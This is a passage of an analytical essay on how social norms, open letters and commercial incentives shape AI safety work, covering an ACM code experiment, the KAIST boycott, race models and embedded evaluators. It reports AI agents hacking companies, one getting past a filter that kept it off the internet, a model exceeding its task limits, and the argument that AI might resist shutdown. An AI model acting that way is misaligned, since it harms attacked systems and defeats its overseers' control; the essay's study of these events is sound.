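A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) helps explain why private approval often has so little effect. Suppose ten engineers at the software company dislike version A. The first will refuse to work on it whatever the others do. The second will refuse if one colleague has already done so, the third if two have, and so on up to the tenth. The first refusal sets off the second, and eventually all ten refuse. If the second engineer needed two colleagues to go first instead of one, only the first would refuse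 and the company would carry on with the other nine, even though a survey of the engineers' opinions would give almost the same results.

On this account, anything that lets engineers see what their colleagues really think could have a large effect. But if only one of the ten engineers signs a petition, for example, the other nine may conclude that nobody agrees with them.

### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

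A professional code puts an injunctive norm in writing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, adopted a code in 1972 and calls it a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested that claim on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

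The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half were told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest were told that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and reduced emissions only during them.

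The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. For example, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw it would have written the test-evading software (43%), compared with 21 of the 56 who did not (38%). With groups of this size, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a modest one. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, which may have had some of the same effect as the code.

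McNamara and colleagues list several earlier studies in other professions that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and others that found no effect. A code may also help in ways that a questionnaire cannot measure. An engineer whose manager asks for version A can point to a published rule when she refuses, which is easier than defending her personal opinion. Engineers at Volkswagen objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities, so a lack of protection may have held them back more than a lack of principles.

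The experiment also produced an unplanned result. When the researchers asked students whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (27%). Students who follow the news may be more careful in general, so remembering the scandal may not have caused the difference. McNamara and colleagues reasonably suggest that developers might learn more from seeing how their own decisions resemble notorious ones.

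### Teaching ethics inside computing courses

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme brings philosophers into ordinary computing classes. A machine learning class might spend a session on what fairness means and then apply it to that week's exercise. Many universities used to leave ethics to a separate course, which students could easily regard as somebody else's subject. The embedded approach is meant to work partly through norms, since the lecturer who teaches the algorithms also shows that thinking about their effects is part of the job.

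The published evaluations report mostly encouraging results on students' attitudes. Kopec and colleagues (2023) found that such sessions at Northeastern University improved students' moral attitudes and that students felt better prepared for ethical questions at work. Horton and colleagues (2022) reported similar gains in interest and confidence at the University of Toronto.

But attitudes are a weak guide to later decisions. Of the 105 professionals in the ACM experiment, 100 said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for an organisation's success, yet 42 would have written the test-evading software. Evaluators could learn more by teaching the ethics session to a random half of the classes and, months later, giving all the students the screening data and an assignment that mentions only accuracy. They could then count how many students in each half checked the gap between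 men and women without a reminder.

### Which arguments machine learning researchers accept

Vael Gates studied persuasion more directly, interviewing 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022. Most had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented two arguments about future AI systems with very general abilities. The alignment argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anybody, an order that nobody knows how to express mathematically. The instrumental incentives argument is that such a system might resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goal afterwards.

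Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation. Others expected normal development to solve the problem, or trusted people to find the faults through testing before release. Some replied that humans are not perfectly aligned with one another either. More than 60% of respondents in robotics, in reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and error) and in safety accepted the argument, but fewer than half of those in computer vision and language processing did.

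Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. If the second figure is accurate, that is a good result for one conversation. But participants were reporting on themselves to an interviewer they had met, there was no comparison group, and a new action at work might be anything from reading a paper to changing a project. One person sorted most of the answers, and Gates skipped some questions when a participant seemed uninterested.

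Gates also helped run a small pilot in which 28 machine learning researchers rated introductions to AI risk. They preferred technical texts, written by machine learning researchers for their own field, to philosophical ones. This fits the idea that respected messengers are more persuasive, although a talk by Gates, who is not an AI researcher, did surprisingly well. The pilot could not separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. To do that, a study would have to show the same text under different names.

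Ratings can mislead because people are poor judges of what influences them. Nolan, Schultz and colleagues surveyed 810 Californians for *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (2008). Respondents rated other people's behaviour as the least important reason for saving energy, yet their beliefs about that behaviour predicted their own behaviour better than any other belief in the survey. Similarly, a researcher who says that a technical argument convinced her may also have been influenced by colleagues who had started to take the subject seriously.

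Lack of knowledge may matter as much as disagreement. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Gates's second argument. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such terms. But people who already worry have more reason to learn these terms, so the correlation doesn't show that explaining them would make others worry.

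It is also hard to predict which researchers a conversation will persuade. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) looked for characteristics that predicted lasting effects, but called the process messy and gave up on publishing the detailed workings. The introduction to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* warns young effective altruism campaigners, who are often worried about AI, against imagining researchers as impressionable versions of themselves. An argument that would persuade a campaigner may not persuade someone with different values.

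### The KAIST boycott of 2018

Persuasion of this kind addresses researchers one at a time, while a boycott puts pressure on a whole institution. In February 2018, KAIST, a leading South Korean science and technology university, opened a research centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. A Korean newspaper reported that the partners would develop autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, asked KAIST for an explanation and, when he received no assurances, organised an open letter.

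More than 50 researchers from about 30 countries signed the boycott letter, which Walsh published in early April, days before a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join any of its projects until the university's president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, answered almost immediately. He said KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons and gave the promise in nearly the letter's words. The researchers called off the boycott within days, and the centre stayed open.

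The boycott very probably caused the promise, because the letter specified who had to make it and what it had to say, and that person made it in those terms within days. The boycott's effect on research is much less certain. If KAIST had never planned such weapons, as Shin maintained, the centre could carry on as before, and if it had planned them, outsiders had no way to check that the plans had changed. The centre's announced topics included object recognition and tracking, which can be used in weapons whether or not a person makes the final decision.

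The conditions were also unusually favourable, because KAIST depended on foreign colleagues for its reputation and could satisfy them while giving up almost nothing. A company that expected to earn billions from a disputed system and did not need academic visitors would have less reason to give in.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Eight years later, employees of the leading AI companies made a much broader appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They published it a week after OpenAI revealed, on 21 July 2026, that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face and had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It added that each company and country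 was under pressure not to slow down alone.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter whose signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes this as a request for the ability to brake if necessary, and notes that the signatories disagree among themselves.

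SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 remained anonymous, according to a copy of that day's list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the total above 1,200 a day later, and Willison (2026) put it at 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

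OpenAI responded in a statement, also reproduced by thezvi, that frontier development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The company hoped to help work on the necessary tools under the US government's leadership. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. On 4 September, the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Later that month, chief executives made their own pledges on pacing.

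The company statement is the clearest of these effects, since OpenAI issued it in response to the letter. The others could well have been prompted by recent events instead. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The state legislators justified their appeal by the danger of models going rogue and called the recent behaviour a "warning shot". They also asked the companies to work together, whereas the employees had appealed to the federal government.

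The letter may still have made it easier to respond to the attack. An engineer who favoured slower development could not previously be sure how many colleagues agreed, but the letter gave her hundreds of names, including those of some of her superiors. In Granovetter's model, the names could matter more than the text. No published evidence shows that a signatory then refused a task or changed a design, and the number of signatures doesn't show whether any did.

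### What a signature costs

Critics of open letters object that signing takes a minute and commits nobody to anything. "Pacing the Frontier" is open to this objection. Axios reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI helped shape the wording, so its employees risked little by supporting it. The letter addressed its demand to a government, and signatories could continue their work as before.

Other letters differ mainly in who would have had to act. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its letter attracted more than 30,000 signatures, though some people listed denied having signed, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. A later statement from the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that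 it is safe and the public supports it. That statement had over 50,000 signatories, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI.

| Letter | Signatories | Who had to act | What the signatories staked |
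|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST boycott, 2018 | More than 50 | One university president | Their own joint projects |
| Six-month pause, 2023 | More than 30,000 | All AI laboratories | Mainly reputation |
| Ban on superintelligence | More than 50,000 | Mainly governments | Mainly reputation |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | Nearly 1,000 | Their own employers | Possibly their standing at work |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1,324 by 2 August | The US government | Little, with company support |

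Of the five letters, the KAIST letter had the fewest signatories and has the best claim to a direct result. The comparison suggests that a decision maker learns more from what signatories offer to give up than from how many there are. But five cases are limited evidence, and the KAIST letter also made the easiest demand.

Defenders can reply that even an easy signature creates a public record. The next time a chief scientist's company speeds up, journalists and colleagues can remind him of what he signed, and that appeal to consistency could work. This doesn't apply to the 267 people who signed anonymously.

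### Conformity and secrecy

A successful norm can make a field less willing to hear objections. Navaie cites an ethnographic study that warns of a monoculture in AI safety research. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) recommended education, ethical standards and norms to promote a culture of responsibility, but also asked how norms could avoid becoming rigid or biased.

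Norms can also divide a field. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argues that the dispute over the six-month pause revealed a conflict of identity between people most concerned about AI's present effects and those most concerned about powerful future systems. Once a safety practice is identified with one camp, members of the other may avoid it, much as some conservative households reacted to the energy reports. In July 2026, researchers could also choose between rival ideals of responsible behaviour. Willison sets "Pacing the Frontier" beside a letter defending openly released models, which appealed to the long tradition of building on other people's technology.

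The best protection is probably to set norms for methods and leave the conclusions open. For example, a norm that authors report the gap between men and women still lets them disagree about how large a gap is acceptable. This approach does not work for a norm against a whole purpose, such as building autonomous weapons, because that norm inevitably takes a side.

Stigma can also encourage secrecy. If colleagues shame the screening group for the gap in version A, the group's easiest response is to leave the gap out of its next paper. A company can stop publishing altogether, and outsiders then lose the information they need to object. Colleagues can reduce this risk by reserving their disapproval for groups that conceal a problem and by making it clear how a group can recover its reputation, as the KAIST signatories did when they stated what would end the boycott.

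Stigma also works better when everyone can recognise the practice it targets. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* predicts that moral disapproval would slow the development of artificial general intelligence. One reader objected that human cloning was the only close precedent, that "doing AI" is a far vaguer category than using human stem cells, and that the whole economy needs the same computers. The author replied that the immense benefits of such AI are speculative. That may weaken the motive to build it, but it does not answer the objection about vagueness. Disapproval of "advancing AI" has a less clear target than disapproval of a weapon that fires by itself, and could fall on anyone from a chip designer to the researchers who test models for bias.

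### Reaching people who are not yet convinced

Finally, persuasion may reach only those who already agree. People who choose an ethics course, sign a letter or accept an interview about AI are probably more receptive than those who don't, which makes success rates look higher than they would be across the field.

Of the 55 participants in Gates's interviews who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had not heard of AI alignment before, so the argument can make sense to people outside the group that developed it. But accepting the argument did not always make people want to work on alignment. Gates asked 55 people, not all of them the same ones, whether they might do alignment research, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 said they would first need to learn more, or have a more specific research question or some incentive. A funder could supply all three, for example with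 a year's salary and a list of open problems.

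## Commercial incentives inside AI companies

A company researcher may accept the arguments for safer AI and still be unable to act on them. Her employer controls the computers, decides which projects get staff, and can refuse to let her publish. The executives above her have to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

### How much of AI research companies control

Companies release nearly all notable AI models but write a small share of the papers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), they released 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities working alone released one. Epoch AI, a research institute, selects the models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive. Among AI publications from 2024 with known author affiliations, universities produced 68% and companies 11.5%.

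Companies also write fewer of the most influential papers than they used to. Stanford HAI counted 19 industry papers among the 100 most cited of 2022, but only six among the 100 most cited of 2024. The count seems to exclude joint papers, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. Citation rankings also change over time, but secrecy probably explains some of the decline. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used to train several of their largest models.

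Epoch AI estimates that computing power has also shifted to the private sector, whose share of global AI computing capacity grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use, so these partners have some influence over what the two developers can attempt.

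Most AI computing capacity is probably used for things other than the leading developers' models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common AI chip, or roughly a tenth of Stanford HAI's figure for the world total. OpenAI's capacity is still about 300 times the number of chips in the British supercomputer Isambard-AI.

The evidence on talent is less clear. The 2024 edition of the AI Index reported that about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022. An unofficial summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the number of new PhDs rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024 and that they took academic jobs instead. The summary could mean all the graduates or only the additional ones, so it is weak evidence that companies have become less attractive to new PhDs.

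### How an employer steers a project

Suppose an engineer at the software company wants to replace version A of the screening model with the fairer version B. Her manager decides whether she can hire two people for the work. She also needs time on the company's computers, which the product teams want for a launch next month. If her project always comes last in the queue, it will fail even if nobody forbids it.

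Many AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which employees receive over several years. If an engineer holds €1 million in shares, delaying a release as a precaution would cost her €50,000 if it lowered their value by 5%. If she resigns in protest, she loses the shares she has not yet received. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing even shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the clause after the report and released former employees from it.

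Employers also control what their researchers publish. In 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She objected and lost her job, though Google described her departure as a resignation. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

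AI companies can reasonably keep some safety research secret. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that a published safety method can help attackers work out how to defeat it. It can also help competitors, since many safety methods make a model more capable. But the same managers decide whether a paper is dangerous or merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which reason they had for withholding it.

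### A race between two companies

Even executives who want to be careful may hesitate to slow down if a rival could overtake them. Suppose two companies are developing the same kind of model. Each can be careful and test thoroughly, or be fast and skip most of the tests. The table gives company A's payoff first and company B's second.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
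| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both are fast and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any fast company, being fast brings 4 − 2 = 2 against a careful rival, compared with 3 for being careful, and 1 − 2 = −1 against a fast rival, compared with 0 for being careful. Being careful is then better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect if the regulator caught every offender.

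A reward of 2 for being careful would change the companies' choices just as well, but somebody would have to pay 4 whenever both complied. If a penalty works, no company has to pay it, so the only cost is enforcement. But the penalty has to cover both companies. If it applied only to A, A would be careful, B would be fast, and A would end up with 0. The same would happen to a company that made a strict promise on its own.

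*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why such a race is more likely in AI than in an industry like pharmaceuticals. Drug companies also want to be first, but customers, courts and regulators have made unsafe products expensive for them. These pressures are weaker in AI, partly because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and developers may not know either. Many of the harms also fall on people who never bought the product.

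Askell and colleagues name five conditions that help companies cooperate. One is trust, and the other four correspond to numbers in the table: a large gain from mutual care (3), a payoff from being careful alone that is not too low (0), a small gain from exploiting a careful rival (4), and a race whose result is bad for everybody (1).

Trust matters once the gain from exploiting a rival is small enough. Suppose large customers begin to avoid developers that skip tests, so that being fast against a careful rival brings only 2.5. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, being careful is better for A when

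3q > 2.5q + (1 − q),

or when q exceeds two thirds. If a government also bought from careful companies, so that being careful alone brought 0.5 instead of 0, A would need only to think B more likely than not to be careful. A public promise that would achieve nothing in the original game could now be enough, provided rivals believed it.

All three authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation, so they had an interest in presenting cooperation between AI companies as harmless. But they are right that companies can agree on minimum testing and still compete on everything else. They also acknowledge that the race depends on there being an advantage to coming first. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think they are often better off.

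### More rivals, more hostility and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models races among any number of AI teams. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's enmity e ranges from 0, if it does not mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

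When no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included, the probability of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ / (en),

or zero if μ is at least en. The table applies their formulas with μ at 1, which means that the greatest possible lead in skill is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Everybody's capability is known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
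| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, risk rises with more teams and more enmity between them. Information also raises it, because a leader who can see that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions, whereas teams that know nothing settle on a middling level of safety. Every case becomes safer when skill matters more to winning (a higher μ), because a team that can win by skill alone has much less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest favouring lines of research in which skipping precautions saves little time, which a funder or research director could do. The model's percentages follow from its assumptions and are not forecasts.

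The result about information concerns only how capable the teams are, so it is not a general argument against transparency. The model does not cover inspectors who confirm that a rival is taking precautions. In the two-company game, such confirmation raises q and makes care more likely. A company that wants to reassure its rivals would therefore do better to publish its test procedures than to announce how close it is to a breakthrough.

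### When penalties slow useful work

Sometimes going faster is worth the risk. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled a race in which a fast team works s times as quickly as a careful one but loses everything with probability r. If the prize for winning is large, two fast teams do better than two careful ones when

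s × (1 − r) > 1.

With s at 1.5, this holds whenever the risk is below 33%. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that teams tend to become careful without any encouragement. Between 33% and 78%, both teams would gain if both were careful, but each can take the whole prize from a careful rival by being fast, so they end up choosing speed.

Han and colleagues then let careful teams slow a fast rival with a penalty, such as reporting it or refusing to work with it, or help a careful one with a reward, such as sharing staff and knowledge. Either response also slows the team that makes it. In the middle range, penalties generally reduced unsafe behaviour more than rewards did, even when they slowed the punishing team as much as the offender. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver a lot and helped the recipient much more than they slowed the giver.

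When the risk is low, a very effective penalty makes teams careful even though both would be better off moving fast, which delays useful products. Rewards did not have this drawback. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that penalties are more effective once people know the risk is high.

This advice needs a correction before a government follows it, because the model counts only what the racing teams lose. Suppose each disaster also costs outsiders as much as careful development is worth to a team. With s at 1.5, speed is then worthwhile when

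1.5 × (1 − r) − r > 1,

which requires a risk below 20% instead of 33%. The more harm a system could do to people outside the company, the weaker the case for sparing its developer a penalty. The model also deals with pressure from competitors, and a regulator may behave differently. The general point still seems sound. A heavy fine for skipping tests makes more sense for a model that can break into computers than for one that sorts holiday photographs.

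### Does safety pay?

Some executives argue that they need neither penalties nor rewards because safety is good for business. A reputation for safety may help a company attract customers and staff, and a model that exceeds the limits of its task is both dangerous and a bad product.

The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety method, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Delaney and colleagues found that 31 of the 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 were about improving human feedback. Another 19 were about explaining how models work internally.

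Other subjects received much less attention. Only two papers dealt with designs that are safe from the outset, for example through a mathematical proof. One other paper deliberately created deceptive models to test safety methods on them, and none dealt with the dangers of several AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues judged that reputation, regulation and usefulness gave companies little reason to do more on these three subjects. The count leaves out unpublished work, and the forecast was partly wrong, since Anthropic has published further studies of deceptive models. Still, the pattern fits the view that companies concentrate on safety work that also improves the product.

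*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) examines these incentives with a model of the AI supply chain. One provider offers a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, but the provider's training benefits every agency, while an agency's own training benefits only itself.

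Competition between the firms generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The provider, however, may invest too little. Suppose safety training would cost the provider €10 million and save each of five firms €3 million, or €15 million in total. If the provider could recover only half of the savings through higher fees, it would get back only €7.5 million and would not do the training, even though the industry, including the provider, would have gained €5 million.

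Tsoy also compares possible remedies. Minimum standards raise investment or leave it unchanged, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Weak rules do not backfire once the model includes competition and bargaining, although an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues had suggested they could. Larger fines for accidents also raise investment but lower profits, while taxpayer-funded subsidies for safety training raise both.

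Tsoy's results support the business case only for ordinary errors that cost the firm money. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare does not directly count accidental harm to consumers. For instance, the applicants whom version A wrongly rejects are not the software company's customers, so their losses cost it little. Safety will probably be profitable where buyers notice its absence and least reliably profitable where outsiders bear the damage.

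### Promises of care and of computing power

Executives can try to bind themselves in advance, usually with a safety framework like those that the new American state laws require. In the framework, a company names the dangerous abilities it will test for and says what it will do if a model has them.

In its original 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The two-company game predicts this quite well, because a company that pauses while its rival carries on gets the lowest payoff in the table, and keeping the promise hurts a company more as the race gets closer. The change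 can be defended as honest, since a pledge that nobody expects the company to keep protects no one, but Anthropic gave up the promise at the stage of the race it was written for.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling for computing power. Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had turned down repeated requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised 20%.

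The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of the chips the company had at the time. A company that has 100,000 chips and promises a fifth of them commits 20,000 to its safety team. If it has 500,000 chips four years later, those 20,000 are 4% of the total. A stronger commitment would reserve a share of the company's capacity each quarter, publish how much of it the safety researchers used, and require the board's consent before a product team could borrow any of it.

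### Pauses and release gates

A release gate is a rule that a company may not release a model until it has passed certain tests. OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it suspended for two weeks the part of its training that prepares models for release, according to Axios. *Path to Astra* (September 2026), from OpenAI, says the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

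In September, an agent in a training run got past a filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI ended that run and paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests.

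These decisions count against the simplest version of the race model, in which a company never stops while its rivals continue. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue. However, it acted after embarrassing incidents, when attention from prosecutors and customers had also made it riskier to carry on, and it decided for itself when to start again. The shelved release is the most encouraging case because the tests led the company to act before a problem occurred.

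Boards can in principle enforce such gates against a chief executive's wishes. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Employees had several reasons to support him, including a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. A board that wants to stop a profitable project needs the support of staff whose savings may depend on that project.

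Investors have fewer options. They can make their money conditional on a safety framework or a board committee that can delay a release, but a popular company can take money from someone who sets weaker conditions. The condition would work better if the largest investors and cloud partners all imposed it, much as a penalty has to cover both companies in the game.

### Evaluators inside the companies

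On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and committed his company to embedding independent evaluators. These outside specialists work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, so they can watch training and question staff as well as test the finished model. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In the original two-company game, such an accord changes none of the payoffs, so it should have no effect. The accord could still help if companies are already close to preferring care, because each of them now knows what the others have promised and can complain if they break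 those promises.

In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked AI companies to embed several evaluators with different expertise and give them full control over what they write. They also said evaluators should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

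Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture does not fit the Forum's conditions well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025 and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. An evaluator in that position has a good deal to lose from a harsh report, even if it is honest.

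On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge because they do not provide employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord required less of the company than the pledge did.

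Making evaluators independent would not solve every problem. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science as well as about the evaluators' independence. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for evaluations. A company that pays its own evaluator can replace it for being strict. An independent body would remove that threat if it chose the evaluators and paid them from a common fund to which every large developer contributed.

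### What a concerned engineer can do

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders cannot decide between the two accounts without seeing the messages. But Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and if he is right, the dismissals could weaken evaluation whatever the reason for them.

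Interview studies suggest that such fears are common in the software industry. For *It's About Power* (2023), David Widder and three colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had had at work. These ranged from simple bugs to military uses and doubts about whether their industry should exist. The engineers generally recognised problems easily but found it much harder to act on them, because they needed the income or a visa tied to the job, or because the organisation rewarded other things. Even engineers in fairly strong positions often failed to resolve their concerns.

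Companies' ethics specialists face similar obstacles. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Sanna Ali and colleagues, 2023) describes workers who had to compete with product launches for attention and could not express their results in the numbers managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Widder's *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), based on 75 interviews, finds that colleagues more readily accepted ethical claims supported by measurements or automated tests than those based on personal experience.

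An engineer who objects to version A would therefore do better to cite the 20-point gap than to say that the model feels unfair, and better still to bring three colleagues. Interviews like these cannot show how often objections succeed, because people with an unresolved grievance may be more willing to talk. But they do suggest that teaching engineers to notice problems may not be enough on its own.

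Legal protection makes it less risky for employees to object. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or authorised colleague within the company, but not to an outside evaluator. Because the danger must be catastrophic, the law would not protect an engineer who reported a discriminatory hiring model. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

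Companies could close part of this gap themselves. Their contracts could allow employees to discuss safety with embedded evaluators without asking a manager first, and guarantee that they would not lose their shares for doing so. The contracts could still forbid employees to pass on trade secrets unrelated to safety. This would demand far less of a company than a pause or a fifth of its computing budget, and it would make every evaluator more useful.

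## Academic freedom and who decides what is beneficial

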